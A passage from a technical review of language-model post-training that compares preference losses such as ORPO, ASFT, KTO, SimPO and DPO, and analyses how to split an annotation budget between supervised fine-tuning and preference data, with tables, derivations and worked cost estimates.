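| SFT | ORPO, full loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO more than doubled the score of plain SFT on the same chosen responses, so the penalty on rejected responses clearly helps. But SFT followed by training on only ORPO's preference term scored 9.3 points higher than one-stage ORPO, a difference more than eight times its standard error. This two-stage method also tied with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard.

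Adding an SFT stage before ORPO, with the supervised term still in the loss, changed the score from 14.8 to 13.4, a difference small enough to be noise. If one-stage ORPO had fallen short because the base model needed to learn the format first, the extra stage should have helped. The score improved when the team removed the supervised term after SFT.

A plausible reason is that the supervised term helps early in training but restricts the model later. Once the model can hold a conversation, the term keeps pulling it towards the chosen responses, and a model that only imitates those responses scores 6.7. For the pair in the worked example with $\lambda=1$, the full loss pushes the chosen response up 2.8 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Without the supervised term, the two pushes are nearly equal (0.63 and 0.58), so training concentrates on what makes one response better than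 the other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues got a similar result when they ran ORPO with its full loss on a different model, Zephyr's SFT model, using $\lambda=0.1$. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 6.4 to 5.0, while DPO raised it from 6.4 to 7.8. Further imitation had also hurt this model in Tunstall and colleagues' test.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' search ranges leave some doubt about the size of the gap in their test. One-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate they tried ($10^{-5}$) and the highest $\lambda$ (1.0). ORPO's full loss after SFT also did best at its highest learning rate, $10^{-6}$. Larger values might have raised both scores, though a nine-point gap would be hard to close by tuning alone. The table also lacks a run that applies ORPO's preference term alone to the base model. The team ran one in a separate experiment, where a small amount of SFT beforehand improved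 results substantially. But they had tuned its settings on a model that had already been through SFT, which may have disadvantaged the base-model run.

The single run doesn't save computation here either. A step of ORPO processes both responses in a pair, while a step of SFT processes only the chosen one. If responses are equally long, two epochs of one-stage ORPO take about a third more computation than one epoch of SFT and one of ORPO's preference term. ORPO needs no reference model in memory, whether or not it follows SFT. The advantage of the single run is simplicity, since a team has one job to schedule and one checkpoint to manage. Lowering the supervised weight partway through a single run might keep that simplicity and recover some of the lost score, but none of these experiments tested this.

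AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, so the same paper's mathematics results are a useful check on the two-stage version. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions, then on pairs of better and worse solutions. They did not run a one-stage version in this experiment. GSM8K accuracy rose from 22.3% for the base model to 66.8% after SFT and 83.0% after preference training with either DPO or ORPO's preference term. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition test, SFT lowered accuracy from 2.9% to 0.8%, and preference training raised it only to between 1% and 1.5%. A separate SFT stage can therefore damage some abilities of a strong base model, even when it helps on easier problems.

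### ASFT and the supervision inside its preference term

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, used the same odds but dropped the comparison between the two responses. Their preference term scores each response separately, rewarding high odds for the chosen one and low odds for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\log\text{odds}(y_l)\big).$$

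This simplifies a great deal. The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, so $\sigma(\log\text{odds}(y))$ is just $\bar p(y)$. The preference term is therefore $-\log\bar p(y_w)-\log(1-\bar p(y_l))$, and its first half is the SFT loss. Adding the separate supervised term gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-(1+\lambda)\log\bar p(y_w)-\lambda\log\big(1-\bar p(y_l)\big).$$

Removing the supervised term from ASFT thus only lowers the weight on supervision. With $\lambda=1$, the ratio between the two parts changes from 2:1 to 1:1. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' test, ASFT after SFT scored 11.4 on AlpacaEval 2 with the extra supervised term and 16.4 without it. Imitation seems to hurt the second stage only when there is too much of it.

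Gorbatovski and colleagues extend the point to ORPO. They show that

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}(y_w)-\log\text{odds}(y_l)\big)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\log\big[\bar p(y_w)(1-\bar p(y_l))+\bar p(y_l)(1-\bar p(y_w))\big],$$

and conclude that ORPO's preference term also contains the SFT loss, which could make the separate supervised term redundant. The algebra is right, but the last logarithm cancels most of the supervision when both responses are improbable. Making both responses in the worked example ten times less probable per token shows the difference.

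| Normalized probabilities (chosen, rejected) | ASFT's preference term | ORPO's preference term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.03, 0.025 | 3.53 | 0.60 |

ASFT's term more than doubles, but ORPO's barely changes. At low probabilities, ORPO's preference term depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two responses, much as the DPO loss depends on changes in that ratio. ORPO's term would probably have the same difficulty as DPO in teaching a base model to stop. This matters less after SFT, because the model already gives competent answers a reasonable probability.

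Wang and colleagues argue from the gradients that ASFT is insensitive to its starting model and needs no SFT model as a reference. Their experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already put through full chat training, so they don't test this claim on a base model. On Arena-Hard, ASFT raised the model's score from 21.9 to 32.5, about the same as DPO's 31.8 and above ORPO's 28.4. The three methods' MT-Bench scores differed by less than 0.1. Wang and colleagues also report more errors in mathematical reasoning.

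In the Llama 3.1 8B test, which did start from a base model, one-stage ASFT scored 14.5 and ORPO 14.8. Their scores diverged only when the preference terms were applied after SFT, with ASFT reaching 16.4 and ORPO 24.1. Part of that gap came from tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues later multiplied the log-odds by an adjustable $\beta$ in runs that began with SFT on UltraChat. This change raised the best AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

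### KTO's reference point

KTO also scores each response separately, but measures change from a reference model, as DPO does. With $\Delta_\theta(y)$ again standing for the change in a response's log-probability since the reference, the loss on one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

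The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current model from the reference model. KTO compares each response's reward with $z_0$, whereas DPO compares the preferred response's reward with that of the rejected response, so KTO needs a label for each response but no pairs.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the model during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average $\Delta_\theta$ over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. The result estimates how much the model has raised the probability of responses in general. They treat $z_0$ as a constant when computing gradients.

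Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a desirable response gains 10 nats of log-probability. If $z_0$ stays at zero, the loss on that response falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the model has raised all responses by the same amount, $z_0$ is also 10 and the loss stays at 0.5. The model can therefore lower the loss only by raising desirable responses more than others. After SFT on the same data, the estimate of $z_0$ soon approaches zero, so developers can fix $z_0$ at zero, but Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the estimate is necessary when KTO starts without SFT.

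Two of their tests suggest that KTO doesn't rely on paired data. On Llama 7B, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO on the full data. On Mistral 7B, they kept only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dialogues. This removed 72% of the training data, but KTO won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT targets, while DPO on all the pairs won 60.0%. The intervals for these win rates overlap, so KTO did at least about as well as DPO.

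Because KTO scores responses separately, its loss also changes when both responses become less probable by the same factor, while the DPO loss stays the same. In the table, both responses become less probable while the gap stays at 10 nats, with $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0$ and both weights at 1.

| Change since the reference (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | KTO loss, both responses |
|---|---|---|
| +5, −5 nats | 0.313 | 0.755 |
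| −5, −15 nats | 0.313 | 0.805 |
| −20, −30 nats | 0.313 | 0.928 |

In the last row, KTO's gradient pushes the chosen response up 2.3 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. KTO is therefore less prone to the joint decline once the two responses have begun to separate, which may be why, without SFT, models trained with KTO ramble less than those trained with DPO.

After SFT, scoring responses separately may be a handicap. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all after SFT on UltraChat. The four that use only the difference between responses beat all four that score them separately. The team suggests that separate scoring uses up model capacity on shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. KTO was not among the eight, but it also scores responses separately. The tie between ORPO and ASFT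 on the base model fits the idea that this handicap matters mainly after SFT, but it is weak evidence because both losses included a supervised term.

### How well KTO works without SFT

The main evidence comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found that KTO alone matched SFT followed by KTO on the 13B and 30B versions of the first Llama. They don't claim this for the 7B model.

Their tentative explanation is that KTO, unlike DPO, kept responses at about their original length without SFT. That would suggest the model still stopped where it should, but it doesn't explain why model size mattered. A larger base model may follow the dialogue format more reliably from the start, leaving less for SFT to teach.

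A later table in the same paper gives scores for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. The team trained it with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the usual rate for DPO, because they had found that KTO works best with larger steps.

| Starting model and training | β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, KTO | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |
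| Llama 3 8B, SFT then KTO | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, KTO | 0.25 | 18.86 | 64.28 | 76.42 |

Skipping SFT raised the AlpacaEval 2 score slightly and lowered GSM8K by 2.3 points. On a test of 1,319 questions, that drop is only a little larger than the standard error of the difference. The values of $\beta$ also differ, because the table lists recommended settings rather than a controlled comparison. These results suggest that SFT made little difference here. Starting from Meta's chat model made a large difference, especially in mathematics, so being able to skip one SFT run on public data doesn't mean a developer can skip everything after pretraining.

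KTO has no plain supervised term, but half of its loss acts much like one. On a desirable response the gradient is

$$-\beta\lambda_D\,s(1-s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad s=\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta(y)-z_0)\big).$$

This points in the same direction as the SFT gradient for that response. At the start $s$ is one half, and a small $\beta$ keeps it close to that, so every desirable response has about the same weight. Training on desirable responses alone should then resemble SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this and got an average of 29.6 over six benchmarks with $\beta=0.01$, compared with 29.7 for SFT. With $\beta=0.1$ the average was 31.1 and the individual scores differed more.

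In a balanced dataset, the undesirable examples initially cancel the desirable examples' push towards anything that good and bad responses share. Raising $\lambda_D$ would preserve part of that push. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable side between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable side. At 1.5, a third of the push towards a shared end marker would remain. This might be an easy way to make KTO more reliable on a base model, but they did not test it in their runs without SFT.

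*KTO*'s favourable results also don't extend to every task. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) found that KTO, like DPO, suffers from the cold-start problem when it trains a base model on mathematics. The findings are compatible because the setups measure different things. In *KTO*, the Llama 13B and 30B models trained on dialogue, and a judge compared their answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. KTO has something to strengthen there because a large base model already writes plausible replies quite often. The same model is less likely to write a full solution that ends in the right number.

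The GSM8K score of 57.92 doesn't contradict the cold start either. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, so that run tested whether the model kept its mathematical ability after KTO, not whether KTO could teach it. The test prompt also contained eight worked examples, which show the model what a solution looks like. The table has no score for the untrained base model, so it's unclear whether KTO raised the result.

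### Losses without a reference model

Papers sometimes present a method without a reference model as if it also removed the need for SFT, but these are separate questions. SimPO, for example, compares the length-normalized log-probabilities of the two responses and requires a minimum gap between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\bar p(y_w)-\beta\log\bar p(y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

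SimPO saves the memory a reference model would take up. But its loss has no supervised term and doesn't change if both responses become less probable by the same factor. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, SimPO did about as well as DPO after SFT on all of UltraChat. They also ran SimPO directly on the base model. Like the other losses, it did substantially better with even a small amount of SFT first.

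KTO can also run without a reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this on Zephyr's SFT model and had to raise $\lambda_D$ to 1.75. This version scored 9.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.5 for ordinary KTO and 7.8 for DPO. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 1.5 or 2.0 instead lowered GSM8K accuracy by several points, so this version needs more careful tuning.

COALA, which trains a small network on top of a frozen language model, also needs no reference model. Feng and Pilanci first train the network to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, then adjust its last layer with a preference loss. This loss uses the probability that one response is preferred over another, not the probability that the model writes a given text. The second step has a single best solution that an optimizer can reliably find, and the method used as little as 17.6% of DPO's computation.

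Feng and Pilanci caution against reading COALA as full-model policy optimization in the style of DPO. The frozen model keeps the habits it acquired in pretraining, and only the small added network can counteract them. COALA may suit a team with a single GPU and a model that already converses well, but it is weak evidence about whether full preference training can start from a base model, because it doesn't train the full model.

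## How much supervised data to use first

On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues got better results from SFT followed by preference training than from one-stage training on the same pairs. A team that can afford some SFT will therefore usually want it, but money spent on demonstrations can't be spent on preference pairs. Developers have used between 1,000 and two million demonstrations. Experiments disagree on how many are enough, partly because some count demonstrations against a fixed budget and others don't.

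### Splitting a fixed number of examples

Mohit Raghavendra, Junmo Kang and Alan Ritter of Georgia Tech studied the trade-off directly in *Balancing the Budget*. Over more than 1,000 training runs, they varied the total number of annotated examples and how that total was split between SFT and DPO. The totals ranged from 100 to 20,000, and SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples. With a total of 10,000 and an SFT share of 25%, for instance, the model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. Each pair counted as one example, and prompts did not count toward the total.

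The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller models from both families as a check. Each run trained a model for one task: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, or solving grade-school math problems. The team used training data that matched the task and left out general-purpose sets such as UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4o to compare the summaries and helpful answers with reference texts, IFEval to score instruction following, and GSM8K to score math.

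With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the total grew, the best results came from using a larger share of preference data, often three pairs for every demonstration. The pattern was much the same for KTO as for DPO. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share.

| Total and SFT share | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
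|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 25% SFT | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 examples, 75% SFT | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The larger dataset's extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs made no visible difference, so pairs being more useful than demonstrations can't fully explain the result. In mathematics, repetition may be part of the reason. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so a set of 15,000 demonstrations must include multiple solutions to many of them.

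The threshold of 1,000 examples is approximate. Raghavendra and colleagues used the same learning rates regardless of the total number of examples, and DPO's was a tenth of SFT's. With 500 pairs, batches of 16 and two epochs, a DPO run makes only about 63 small updates, so SFT's advantage with few examples could be partly because DPO had barely started training. Small preference sets also had little effect in Feng and Yang's sonnet experiment, which used 65 to 325 pairs.

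### The cold start in mathematics

Raghavendra and colleagues also ran DPO on base models without any demonstrations. The 1B and 3B Llama models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8B model improved at summarization and instruction following once it had enough preference pairs, but only modestly in mathematics.

To find out how few demonstrations are enough, Raghavendra and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 examples and made 1,000, 100 or none of them demonstrations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following, using both DPO and KTO. Even a small number of demonstrations helped with either loss. In mathematics, they report gains of 15–20% on GSM8K from giving SFT less than a tenth of the budget. Instruction following improved more gradually.

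They then read 50 GSM8K answers from each model by hand. The system message specified numbered steps followed by the final number on its own line. The base model often gave a short answer with no reasoning instead. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted more steps, but it did not learn the exact format and was hardly more accurate. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs, it followed the format and got many more answers right. The average answer lengths show the same difference.

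| Model | Average answer length, characters |
|---|---|
| Base model | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| 10,000 pairs, no demonstrations | 568 |
| Answers in the training data | 457 |

One question is about the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than the boots; one pair costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model outputs $200. The model trained only on preference pairs starts with some algebra, then repeats a meaningless line about the total cost. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations sets out the steps properly but subtracts the $5 instead of adding it. Only the model trained on both kinds of data produces the correct answer. In this example, the demonstrations taught the layout and the preference pairs may have helped with the reasoning, though one question can't establish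 this.

The mathematics result is complicated because the run with no demonstrations still depended indirectly on 1,000 of them, through its preference pairs. The team found no suitable public set of pairs, so they sampled responses from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations, and used GPT-4o to score the responses for correctness and format.

It also means that both responses in a typical pair probably followed the required layout. The DPO loss does little to teach what both responses share, and layout was what the base model lacked. A model that starts DPO after 1,000 demonstrations closely resembles the model that wrote the pairs, which is the situation DPO was designed for. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs some SFT before training on pairs of this kind. Pairs in which the rejected answer ignores the layout might work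 better on a base model, but the team did not try them.

Results with a lower β fit this explanation. Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO on the base model with β below the usual 0.1, using 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and mathematics scores rose only slightly. Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it should have helped more if that penalty had been the main obstacle.

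### What 10% of UltraChat means

Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data without reducing the preference data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 dialogues). They then applied each of eight preference losses to the seven resulting models and the base model, using the UltraFeedback pairs, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

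With about 10% of the dialogues, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score. For a loss that scores 28 with the full set, the shortfall is at most 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. The remaining 187,000 dialogues therefore made very little measurable difference on this benchmark.

The choice of loss mattered more when SFT data was scarce. With 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, gave the best results. Both measure change from a reference model. SimPO and ORPO, whose preference terms don't use a reference model, did worse in this range.

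All eight losses did substantially worse from the base model, but the team had reused settings tuned after SFT on all of UltraChat, including learning rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. In the team's one-stage runs, the base model did best at $6\times10^{-6}$ for ASFT and $10^{-5}$ for ORPO, about 9 and 20 times the rates used here for those methods. The one-stage losses included a supervised term, so the best rate for a preference term alone may be different. Still, the test probably understates what direct training can do, and it may also understate the results after 1% or 3% of the SFT data. If so, a well-tuned run would need less than 10%.

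Both experiments are easy to summarize as "10% is enough", but they mean very different amounts of data.

| | *Balancing the Budget*, cold-start test | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of what | All annotated examples | The UltraChat dialogues |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 single answers | About 20,800 multi-turn dialogues |
| Preference pairs | 9,000 | About 61,000 |
| SFT share of all examples | 10% | 25% |
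| SFT updates | About 125 | About 160 |
| What the model had to learn | One narrow task | Open-ended chat |

The twentyfold difference in demonstrations is partly due to the difference in tasks. Grade-school mathematics in a fixed layout needs one kind of answer, while AlpacaEval's prompts cover recipes, code, letters and much else.

The model trained on 1% of UltraChat may have done worse because it had too little training as well as too little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 128, so this model had only about 16 updates (last numerical row). The row's update counts are estimates from the published batch sizes and epochs, and the updates differ in size because the learning rates and the number of trained parameters differ. Training for ten epochs on the same 2,079 dialogues would help separate the two explanations, and a team with a small dataset should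 try something like this before it buys more data.

### LIMA and the case for a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that about 1,000 demonstrations might be enough. The researchers trained the 65-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, and did no preference training. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and they wrote 200 of the answers themselves.

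"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested what it called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA as good as or better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA 65B model trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca set. The workers rated it as good as or better than GPT-4 in only 43% of cases, so LIMA was impressive for its data but not equal to the best models of 2023.

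Zhou and colleagues added an end-of-turn token that the base model had never seen, so LIMA had to learn from these 1,000 examples to end its answers with it. They repeated the examples many times and chose a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates. This is close to the estimates in the table above, and to the few hundred updates after which Lambert's small OLMo 2 model gave concise answers and stopped. This isn't a firm rule, but several successful small SFT runs seem to need at least a hundred or so updates, however few examples they use.

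Smaller models may need more data. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 7B version of LLaMA, 1,000 examples could be enough, but using at least 2,000 made training more stable. Enlarging the training set by as much as sixteenfold with examples from the same filtered source did not improve the helpfulness grades from ChatGPT.

A few examples can also correct a specific weakness. LIMA's original training set contained no dialogues, and the model failed to follow the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. Adding 30 dialogues and retraining cut failures from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. Refusals were less reliable. With 13 safety examples in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

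*LIMA* has no preference stage, so it doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations are enough before DPO. Its plateau is in helpfulness grades, and reasoning may behave differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found in 2024 that format and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. In the 2026 paper's own experiments on OLMo 2 1B, demonstrations that taught only the form of an answer were enough for reinforcement learning to start improving the reasoning. This suggests that a small SFT set can leave reasoning to the next stage. But that base model had probably already seen instructions in mid-training, so an older one might need more demonstrations.

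Large developers use far more data than any of these amounts. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists the Olmo team's public instruction data at 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs, an SFT share of 89%. This is weak evidence against *Balancing the Budget*, because a general assistant has to cover many tasks and an organization that can generate or collect demonstrations cheaply has little reason to ration them. The figures also show only how much data the team released, which may be more than it needed.

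### How precise the split has to be

Later tests with a fixed total mostly favour a modest SFT share, although they use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning to predict protein functions. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was highest with 4,000 examples for SFT.

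| Demonstrations | Examples for reinforcement learning | F1, familiar distribution | F1, new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.277 | 0.318 |

Going from none to 4,000 demonstrations mattered far more than going from 4,000 to 10,000. The experiment tested nothing between 0 and 20%, so fewer than 4,000 might have done as well. *SPEAR* (2026) varied the share in steps of 10% while training Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. Performance peaked at 30% and then gradually declined.

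Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, followed up *Balancing the Budget* on the same four tasks. They used models of up to 14 billion parameters and trained with DPO or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. Instead of looking for one best share, they looked for every share $r$ that comes close enough to it:

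$$P(r)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'}P(r').$$

Here $P(r)$ is the model's score when SFT receives the share $r$ of the budget, and $\varepsilon$ is the drop in score a team will accept. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, acceptable values of $r$ covered 55% to 75% of the range from 0 to 1 on most tasks for the 7B and 8B models. The researchers drew these conclusions from budgets of 5,000 examples or more, because scores at smaller budgets were noisy and sometimes fell as data was added. This is another reason not to treat 1,000 examples as a sharp boundary.

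A 10% tolerance is fairly generous. If the best split reaches 80% on GSM8K, a split that reaches 72% also falls within the tolerance, and most teams would want those eight points. A wide range of acceptable splits can also mean that training had little effect at any split. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and only about 2.3 at the larger budgets.

Wang and colleagues compared splitting the budget equally with using a share chosen from tests on the smallest model in the same family. At a tolerance of 5%, the equal split was often a poor choice. The table shows how often each method was acceptable for the larger models.

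| Task and family | Share chosen on a small model | Fixed 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 95% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 90% | 60% |

The researchers suggest training the small model at the full intended budget with SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. From these runs, they suggest finding the lowest and highest shares that score within 5–10% of the best and using the midpoint for the large model. Across their existing runs on models from 1B to 8B, this gave an acceptable share in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance. The five small runs together cost about $2.10 in computing time, as much as one run of the 8B model.

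In two studies, additional SFT improved results without reducing the data for the next stage. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) found that additional SFT data for recognizing emotions also improved the model after reinforcement learning. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a model trained to detect software vulnerabilities kept improving with more epochs of SFT, with both DPO and ORPO, and DPO depended on the extra epochs more than ORPO. Both results are compatible with a best share of 20% or 30% under a fixed budget, where each extra demonstration leaves less for the next stage.

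The best split may also differ when the fixed budget is for computation rather than annotation. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that a larger fine-tuning budget should shift the split towards SFT, the opposite of the trend Raghavendra and colleagues measured. It also predicts that better pretraining should shift the split towards reinforcement learning. These predictions come from a simplified mathematical model, so the measured trend is the better guide for a team that pays mainly for annotation.

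### A worked budget

The calculations so far mostly assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate their mathematics data in early 2025, they paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference example, about half as much. For human annotation, they cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference judgement.

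Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results for mathematics and instruction following, varying the cost of a demonstration relative to a preference pair from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the budget on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs. The range of acceptable splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, making the exact split less important.

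If a team has a budget $B$, spends the share $r$ of it on SFT, and pays $c_S$ per demonstration and $c_P$ per pair, it can buy

$$n_S=\frac{rB}{c_S}\quad\text{demonstrations and}\quad n_P=\frac{(1-r)B}{c_P}\quad\text{pairs.}$$

Suppose a team has $10,000 to train an 8B base model for one task, and pays people $1.00 for each demonstration and $0.67 for each pair of responses they compare. The prompts and the responses in the pairs are free.

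| Share of money for SFT | Demonstrations | Pairs | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 14,900 | Weak in mathematics, better on style tasks |
| 10% | 1,000 | 13,400 | The cold-start test, on two tasks |
| 25% | 2,500 | 11,200 | Among the best splits in *Balancing the Budget* |
| 50% | 5,000 | 7,500 | Acceptable on some tasks, too much or too little SFT on others |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | Best only at totals below about 1,000 |

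The 25% row is a sensible default. Its total of 13,700 examples is within the range Raghavendra and colleagues tested, and the cost ratio of 1.5 lies between two they examined. With only $500, the team should buy 500 demonstrations and skip preference training.

Other parts of the recommendation are extrapolated. The experiments behind it used LoRA, so full fine-tuning may favour a different split. The mathematics data was machine-written, and human answers vary more in style. None of the DPO experiments used a model larger than 14 billion parameters, and each trained and tested on a single task.

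For a general chat model, the closest evidence is the UltraChat test, which suggests using 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues. Even at $1.00 each, 10,000 would use up the whole budget, and a multi-turn dialogue costs more to write than a single answer. A team building a chat model on this budget would probably do better to take its demonstrations from a public dataset and spend the money on preference data, though none of these experiments tested that approach.

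The example also falls outside the tested range if demonstrations are expensive. If each one needs a specialist and costs $10, 25% of the budget pays for only 250, and the 1,000 used in the cold-start test would take all of it. The chosen responses in the preference pairs could then serve as additional demonstrations at no extra cost. The evidence on this is mixed. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided using the same prompts in both stages because doing so gave worse results in early trials, but Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraFeedback for both and got good results.

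The small-model procedure needs data for every split it tests, so to compare all five, the team would need 10,000 demonstrations and 14,900 pairs, which would cost $20,000. The procedure makes sense when a similar public dataset exists. Otherwise, the team could buy data in stages, starting with 1,000 demonstrations and 3,000 pairs for about $3,000. Training once with all the demonstrations and once with half of them would show whether more are likely to help.

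With machine annotation, the catch nearly disappears. At the GPT-4o prices above, 2,500 demonstrations and 11,200 pairs cost about $18. Computing then becomes a noticeable part of the total cost. Raghavendra and colleagues put it at $0.00001 per example, but their figures of $1.75 an hour and 10,000 examples an hour work out to $0.000175. Wang and colleagues measured up to $0.0003 for DPO on an 8B model. Even so, the data for all five splits costs about $40, and the team can train the model it intends to use on each split.

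## Choosing the supervised data and when to stop

A team that keeps the SFT stage still has to decide what the model should imitate. The preference set already has a chosen response for every prompt, so the easiest option is to train on those responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues got good results doing this with UltraFeedback. But Tunstall and colleagues saw their model get worse after an epoch of SFT on the top-ranked responses, and *Olmo 3* reports the same problem. The starting models probably explain the difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from a base model, while the other two models had already been through SFT and may have written better answers than the ones in the data.

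### Chosen responses that are worse than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed every UltraFeedback response from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. They then trained two of Meta's chat models on the remaining pairs, each once with SFT on the chosen responses and once with DPO. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

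| Starting model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered both models' performance towards that of the weaker models that wrote the responses, while DPO gave small gains. A second test used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.3. With the preferences reversed, DPO lowered the average to 63.2. Geng and colleagues conclude that preference training can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen responses, as long as these are better than the rejected ones in some useful way.

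In a toy version of the experiment, a response counts as better if it has more bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
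| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

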